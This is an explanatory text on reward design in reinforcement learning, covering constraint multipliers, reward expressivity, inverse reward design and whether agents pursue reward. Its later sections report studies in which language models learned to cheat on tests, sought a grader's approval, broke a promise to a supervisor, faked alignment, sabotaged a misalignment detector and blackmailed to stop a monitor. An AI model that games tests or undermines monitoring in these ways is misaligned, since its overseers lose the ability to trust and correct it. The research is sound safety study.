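An algorithm can enforce a limit only on the event it measures. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, a user asks how a character in a novel might pick a lock, and the language model answers that this takes a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. An earlier harmfulness model scored this answer 0.80, which counts as unsafe, apparently because of the words it contained, while their own model scored it 0.05. With the earlier model, the penalty multiplier would keep rising until the language model avoided talking about locks.

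The designer must also choose the limit, and Spoor and colleagues observe that researchers often set it arbitrarily. In PointCircle, tightening the limit below about 20 loses a lot of return, while relaxing it beyond 20 gains little. A designer can learn this only by training agents at many penalties, which is the work that constraints were supposed to save. A limit can also be too strict for the task. If the courier may enter the bed on only one trip in twenty, its detour never meets the limit, and λ climbs past 3.44 to 59.05. The robot then meets the limit by staying in the depot half the time. With a limit of zero, λ can never fall, so any overshoot is permanent. The 2023 robot study found that multiplier methods could not earn a reasonable reward under a limit of zero, and attributed this to unstable training.

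A limit on the average also permits some very bad episodes. *Saute RL* compares costs during training in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards:

| Method | Task reward | Average cost | Cost reached in the worst 10% of episodes | Cost reached in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Multiplier with controller | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
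| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier lowered the average cost, but the worst episodes were worse than with no constraint. Sauté includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's state, so the agent can detect during an episode when it has used up its allowed violations. Singh and colleagues' whole-episode scores in Craftax served the same purpose.

The courier also trampled the flowers on every trip for 39 updates before its penalty was large enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that multiplier methods do not prevent violations during learning, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards. One safeguard checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one, which requires knowing in advance which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and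 colleagues, 2025) explains that many unsafe actions then lead to the same replacement and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell a slightly unsafe choice from a very unsafe one. Designers commonly solve this by adding a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

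## What a reward can express and what the agent learns from it

Limits and multipliers help a designer choose the size of a penalty. The designer still assumes that numbers assigned to single actions can describe the intended behaviour and that an agent trained on those numbers will learn the intention behind them, but either assumption can be wrong.

### Behaviour that no reward describes

Suppose the courier robot drives through two corridors on every delivery and can keep to the left or the right in each. The designer doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both, so that people know where to expect it. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and b_L and b_R the rewards in the second. Without discounting, the robot's four policies earn the following totals:

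| First corridor | Second corridor | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a_L + b_L | yes |
| Right | Right | a_R + b_R | yes |
| Left | Right | a_L + b_R | no |
| Right | Left | a_R + b_L | no |

Whatever rewards the designer picks, the totals for the two acceptable policies add up to the same amount as the totals for the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

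In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a two-state example like this one to prove that some sets of acceptable policies match no Markov reward function. A reward function matches a set if it makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. Markov rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In a grid world, for example, no Markov reward expresses the task "always move in the same direction" if any of the four directions will do.

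Their simplest counterexample has two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Every reward function gives both policies the same return, so no reward function can make one better than the other. This case matters less in practice, because the agent behaves the same way under both policies.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Sometimes a reward can express the task if the acceptable policies only have to earn more than the unacceptable ones, without earning the same amount as each other. If "right, then left" were the only unacceptable policy in the corridors, no reward could make the other three exactly equal and still exclude it.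 But a penalty of 1 for keeping right in the first corridor and another for keeping left in the second would give the acceptable policies totals of 0, −1 and −1, and the unacceptable one −2.

The same paper gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. The designer supplies the rules of the environment and the list of acceptable policies. For each acceptable policy, and each unlisted policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, the algorithm calculates how often the agent can expect to visit each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these visit counts. The algorithm then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions, to find rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and each of these unlisted policies a return at least ε lower,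 with ε as large as possible.

If the largest possible ε is above zero, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no reward does. Checking the neighbours is enough because a policy that no single change can improve is optimal. In the corridors, both unacceptable policies are neighbours of the acceptable ones, and adding their two conditions shows that ε cannot be above zero.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if rewards can take any value. If the designer must choose from a fixed set of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Labelling actions as good, bad or neutral is therefore easier than choosing numbers, unless the designer needs the labels to produce one exact set of policies.

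Designers can often avoid this limit by giving the agent more information. If the robot's state in the second corridor includes the side it used in the first, a penalty for switching sides expresses the task exactly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple procedure for building richer states resolves the two-state counterexample.

Another way is to use several reward numbers at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that this can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the corridor example, the designer could add a second number that is +1 for keeping right in the first corridor and −1 for keeping right in the second, and require that number to total 0. A robot that picked its side at random in each corridor would also average 0, so the requirement works only for robots that do not act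 at random.

The designer must also know where the agent will work. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressed by some reward function in each of two environments, even though no single reward function expresses it in both. Suppose the designer wants the courier robot to cut through a bed of daisies, where the detour takes 7 steps, but to go around a bed of orchids, where it takes 20. If the robot cannot tell the flowers apart, no single penalty for entering the bed will work, because it would have to be below 3.10 for the daisies and above 7.50 for the orchids.

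### A price or a prohibition

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty that works perfectly in one garden. A penalty of 4 keeps the courier out of the flowers when a parcel is worth 10. If the designer later introduces express parcels worth 20, the penalty needed to keep it out rises to 6.20, and at 4 the courier crosses the bed with every express parcel. A prohibition would keep it out regardless of the parcel's value.

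The usual reply is that this difference disappears in a known task, because the robot can gain only so much by crossing, and any penalty above that amount has the same effect as a ban. The theorem by Massiani and colleagues makes this precise for failures that the agent can avoid with certainty. For a limit on average cost, *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly proves that a large enough fixed penalty on the excess leads to the same optimal policies as the limit itself.

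The reply is sound, but it depends on the designer knowing the largest possible gain. The courier broke its ban for the express parcel because nobody had anticipated that parcel. A penalty of a million would outweigh the reward for any parcel, but if the detour is slippery, it would also keep the robot in its depot, because the robot might slip into the flowers. A prohibition on deliberately driving into the flowers would still let the robot leave, since a slip does not break it. The designer can come closer to such a rule by penalising the deliberate step into the flowers instead of the state of being in them, or by blocking forbidden actions outside the reward, as the artificial conscience nearly did in the text games.

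Penalties have an advantage over bans in emergencies. A courier carrying a defibrillator to someone having a heart attack should drive over the flowers, and a ban would need an exception written in advance. But the penalty leads to the right choice only if the designer has also valued the defibrillator correctly. Abel and colleagues quote earlier researchers on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

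### Reading the reward as evidence

Designers choose rewards and penalties for the situations they have in mind. Suppose the designer of the courier robot tested it only in gardens without ponds and never thought to include ponds in the reward function. A robot that takes the function literally acts as if driving into a pond carries no penalty. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

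The robot has good evidence about flower beds and should be confident about them, because a penalty below 3.10 would have sent it through the flowers during testing, and the designer would presumably have corrected the penalty. It has almost no evidence about ponds and should be uncertain about them. The test garden had no pond, so any reward or penalty for ponds would have produced the same behaviour.

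To calculate this, the method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × T)

T is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β represents the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. An exact calculation would require solving the task for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the robot works out what the written reward would make it do in training, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers the true reward from those demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be one the designer can write, so a simple written reward can be evidence of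 a more complicated true reward.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose it thinks the true reward for entering a pond on its short route is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. If it planned with the average, 0, it would drive in, just like the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. Here the worst case is −10, which makes the route through the pond worth −0.9 and the detour 5.31, so the robot takes the detour.

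"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer's reward favoured short routes that avoided grass. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava, which the designer had not considered. Robots that took the reward literally drove through lava when it was in the way, while robots using inverse reward design avoided it.

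A second test imitated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. A robot that followed the reward literally could head for the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot allowed for the possibility that the designer meant the reward to depend on either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

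In the hardest version, the robot had only 50 measurements for each square and no lava detector. The method still helped when the reward was a direct function of these measurements. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot began to plan.

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should eventually ask the designer about unfamiliar things. Their method also has to solve the whole planning problem repeatedly, which is practical only in small worlds, and it cannot infer a true reward outside the set it considers. They simulated the designer, so the experiment does not show whether real designers make the mistakes the method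 assumes.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

In inverse reward design, the agent interprets an explicit reward function, which many trained agents don't have. The training algorithm uses the reward to update the parameters of a neural network, which can run without the reward after training.

Suppose a tea robot controlled by such a network stays off the rug after training. It may have learned to avoid rugs, cats or penalties. As long as the cat sleeps on the rug and the penalty detector works, the robot behaves the same way and receives the same reward in all three cases. Only a robot that avoids penalties would cross the rug again if the designer disconnected the detector, and only one that avoids cats would change its route if the cat moved to the hall. Wang and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem. A reward compresses many human concerns into one score, so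 very different behaviours, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one, can receive the same score.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will generally not pursue reward for its own sake. It calls an agent a reward optimiser if the agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

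Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are for recognising trash, picking it up and putting it away. When the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because its training hasn't strengthened plans to do so. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would gradually turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

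Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many as possible.

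Some algorithms are guaranteed to eventually find the policy with the highest return, but only if the agent tries, or at least evaluates, every option. Another objection uses these guarantees to argue that an agent must end up pressing the button if doing so brings the most reward. Turner compares this to an algorithm that would force a person to travel across the world for a drug because the drug would be highly rewarding. Real agents do not explore every option, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

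On Turner's view, a bonus of 2 for a level cup strengthens whatever the robot was doing when the bonus arrived. The robot does not learn from it how good a level cup is, so the designer should ask which habits the bonus will produce. Turner later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly. It applies less directly to Q-learning, where the agent chooses actions by their predicted return.

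Several replies accept the mechanism but dispute the conclusion. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, even a simple policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that calculates how to get reward. In its example, the rewarding choice can switch without warning, and the agent learns to change its choice after five failures because it takes that many to make a switch likely. The trained network in effect keeps a model of its environment and uses it to maximise reward, although the training algorithm contains no such model.

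*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) leaves open which motivations an AI learns from training. An AI that wants reward, one with a collection of context-dependent habits and one with an unrelated long-term goal can all earn high reward, so high reward is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward is only one of several similar motives, some of them at least as plausible, and that these carry different risks.

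Language models may also differ from Turner's trash robot. The robot learns about the button after its habits have formed, but a language model has already read about rewards, graders and tests when reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore produce thoughts early in training about what a grader wants, and if these thoughts lead to reward, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen them. Turner acknowledged that the essay had not analysed the effect of this earlier training.

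### A test of reward-seeking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests whether a model is trying to please its grader. If it is, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python), while the developer prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks.

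The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the first style. If one copy uses list comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the other in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. Setting the grader against another authority matters because otherwise a model that had merely learned to prefer list comprehensions from its reading would look like a reward-seeker.

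Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without the tool. Whether it broke the promise depended heavily on whether the researchers had taught it that graders reward completion or honesty.

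They checked the measure on models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. The gap was 86 points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The increase was much smaller for a second model, whose hacking was weaker.

These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim, since ordinary training for capabilities did make a model more responsive to what it believed graders wanted. They don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because a model that pleased the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification, could score the same. Choosing a coding style is also a much weaker sign than giving up a task to seize the reward button. In one example that comes closer to Turner's definition, a late version of the model was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note about a grader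 that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4.

A penalty for misconduct may give a model the goal of behaving well, or it may only teach the model that the grader is checking for misconduct. In either case, the model behaves well during grading.

### The same rewards in a different frame

If the effect of a reward depends on the thoughts that led to it, models that understand their actions differently should learn different things from the same rewards. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported such a case. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on their study, they gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where cheating worked.

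The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's code, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats but not in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

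The researchers then tried five additions to the training prompt. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated and received the reward for it, but its wider behaviour returned almost to normal. This technique is called inoculation prompting. Removing the opportunities to cheat also worked, and making cheating fail half the time roughly halved the harm.

The commentary also reports a dispute about how useful this is. A member of OpenAI's red team (staff who look for ways to make models misbehave) saw it as good news that developers can break the link between cheating and malice. Oliver Habryka objected that a developer can call cheating acceptable in a game-like exercise but not on a task that matters.

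Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Afterwards, they averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a violation to expand its role.

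Five training runs without special framing scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With a prompt that called cheating aligned behaviour, the model also cheated, but it scored very similarly to models that had never learned to cheat.

The main aim of Jose and Stastny was to find out whether a model could carry this framing into training as a belief, without needing it in every prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to approve of cheating and defended this view under challenge. Yet after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. (The documents had already raised one of the ten measures, but leaving it out did not change the overall result.)

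A different set of documents, which linked cheating with judging acts by their consequences, did affect what the model learned. Once it had learned to cheat, it judged acts this way much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can undo an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, with a fairly small amount of text.

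The wider misbehaviour does not appear in every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models regularly learned to cheat, but their other behaviour varied. One run of Olmo-7B, a small model, framed a colleague in 65% of trials but acted against the monitoring system in only 4%. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four, hardly changed when trained with hints in its prompt.

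Prompts that permitted cheating, known as inoculation prompts, brought no clear benefit in this study, and runs that used them had the highest rates on two measures. But the researchers tried them only on Olmo-7B, in a setting where a comparable run averaged just 4.3% misaligned responses, so there was little misalignment to reduce. Golechha and colleagues suggest that weaker models may not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does. If so, rewarding them for cheating would teach them less about what kind of model they are.

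Even where the framing works, it may only hide the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, similar to those in the training examples, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A version trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

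That experiment used supervised training on fixed examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt in place, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. The misalignment disappeared with prompts that were only similar. Training on its own answers did not reliably help a second model, Qwen3-32B. A developer who reframes a reward in this way has to test the trained model with prompts like those used in training, because ordinary questions may not reveal what it has learned.
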